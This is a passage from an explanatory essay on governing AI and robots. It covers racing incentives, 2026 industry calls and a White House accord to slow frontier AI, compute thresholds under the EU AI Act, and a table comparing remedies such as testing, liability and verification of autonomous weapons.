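| **Company tests fully** | 3 each | Company 1, rival 4 |
| **Company ships early** | Company 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

The company gains a point by shipping early, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both ship early and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. If a fine or a liability claim imposes a 2-point penalty for shipping early, testing earns 3 points instead of 2 against a rival that tests, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that ships early.

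If only one of them faces the penalty, it tests and its rival takes the 4 points. Companies use this argument against national rules. It is weak for products because a foreign rival can face the same penalty. The EU's safety and liability laws, for example, apply to any robot sold there, wherever the maker is based. The argument is much stronger for weapons because an air force can fly a new aircraft without its enemy's approval.

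Shipping early may also risk a disaster that harms both sides. If both players lose 2 points whenever at least one ships early, testing becomes the best reply to a rival that tests (3 against 2), but shipping early is still the best reply to one that ships early (0 against −1). Each side would test if it could be sure the other would too. Inspections might then be enough to solve the problem, whereas in the original game they would only confirm that the rival was cheating. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI down comes from different beliefs about the size of that shared loss.

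In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI and found that the danger could rise as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind may take a risk to catch up. Inspectors would therefore do better to share evidence that a rival is following safety rules than details of its progress.

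Perlo and colleagues consider the more hopeful possibility that customers will reward the safest makers, but they expect the pressure to ship quickly to be stronger. Cruise's history partly supports the hopeful view, though a regulator had to act before the market did. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the 2023 accident in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

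### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

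Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but nothing stops it from changing its mind when a rival releases something better. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Opponents of a slowdown also commonly argue that a country that slows down alone lets its rival take the lead, as in the first version of the table.

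On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the accord nor the arrangement with China limits what anyone may build.

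These measures mainly target general models and would affect machines unevenly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Google and Nvidia make models for robots, which their auditors could examine. Tesla, Figure, Aurora and Anduril did not sign, nor did any Chinese robot maker. Slower progress in general models would hold back planners such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, which is based on a general model. It would have little effect on Helix 2.5, which learned its chores from recordings of people and robots, or on a small agent that learned dogfighting in a simulator.

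Rules based on the amount of computing used in training would miss most robots too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of data. If a robot model with 7 billion parameters were trained on 5 trillion tokens, including its original training on web data, that would take about 2 × 10²³ calculations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

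Military machines are even further from any limit. The AI Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, and the American government is revising its weapons directive to speed up deployment. The incident channel could help if a drone strayed over a border and both sides needed to establish quickly that it was a mistake, but only if their armed forces agreed to use it.

### Comparing the remedies

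| Remedy | Works best against | Main weakness | If a rival state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Falls, collisions and failed stops | Misses rare faults | Still protects people at home |
| Incident reporting | Faults that appear only in use | Somebody may have to be hurt first | Still works at home |
| Licensing | Large fleets that could fail or be hijacked together | Slow, and easier for big companies to afford | Still works at home |
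| Liability | Injuries with a known victim and maker | A company can't pay for a catastrophe | Reaches foreign makers with assets or importers at home |
| Limits on military use | Coups and accidental escalation | The government polices itself | Hard to sustain |
| Verification between states | Fear that the other side is cheating | Software is easy to hide and change | Impossible |

The first four don't depend on a rival's consent, so a government can start with them. Testing and reporting would also produce the injury rates that insurers, courts and licensing authorities lack. A licence makes most sense once a fleet is large enough for one bad update to hurt many people. It could require the operator to rehearse a fleet-wide stop and carry insurance, since a start-up with €5 million in the bank can't pay €50 million in claims. Perlo and colleagues also ask whether the law should let robots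 build other robots. UBTech's plant already uses robots to do part of this work, and a licence would be a natural place to set conditions on it.

None of these four does much about the economic harms Perlo and colleagues describe, because a robot can pass every test and still put people out of work. In the United States, the WARN Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs but doesn't provide replacement income. Perlo and colleagues want governments to decide now who would qualify for help and how workers would prove that a robot replaced them. That proof may be impossible if a factory automates slowly and stops hiring, so a program that helps anyone who loses work, whatever the cause, would be easier to run.

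Limits on military use and agreements between states are the most important rules for preventing the worst outcomes, and the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can't learn by counting aircraft whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that step after they leave.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. For every attack, the armed force would store a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would also compute a short code from the record and store the code where it could not change it later. If another country questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check that it still produced the same code. A state could keep its tactics secret in most cases, but inspectors could catch it if it rewrote the record of a disputed attack. They could see how many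 seconds the operator had, but not whether the operator thought about the decision or merely pressed a button. A state could also leave some weapons out of the scheme.
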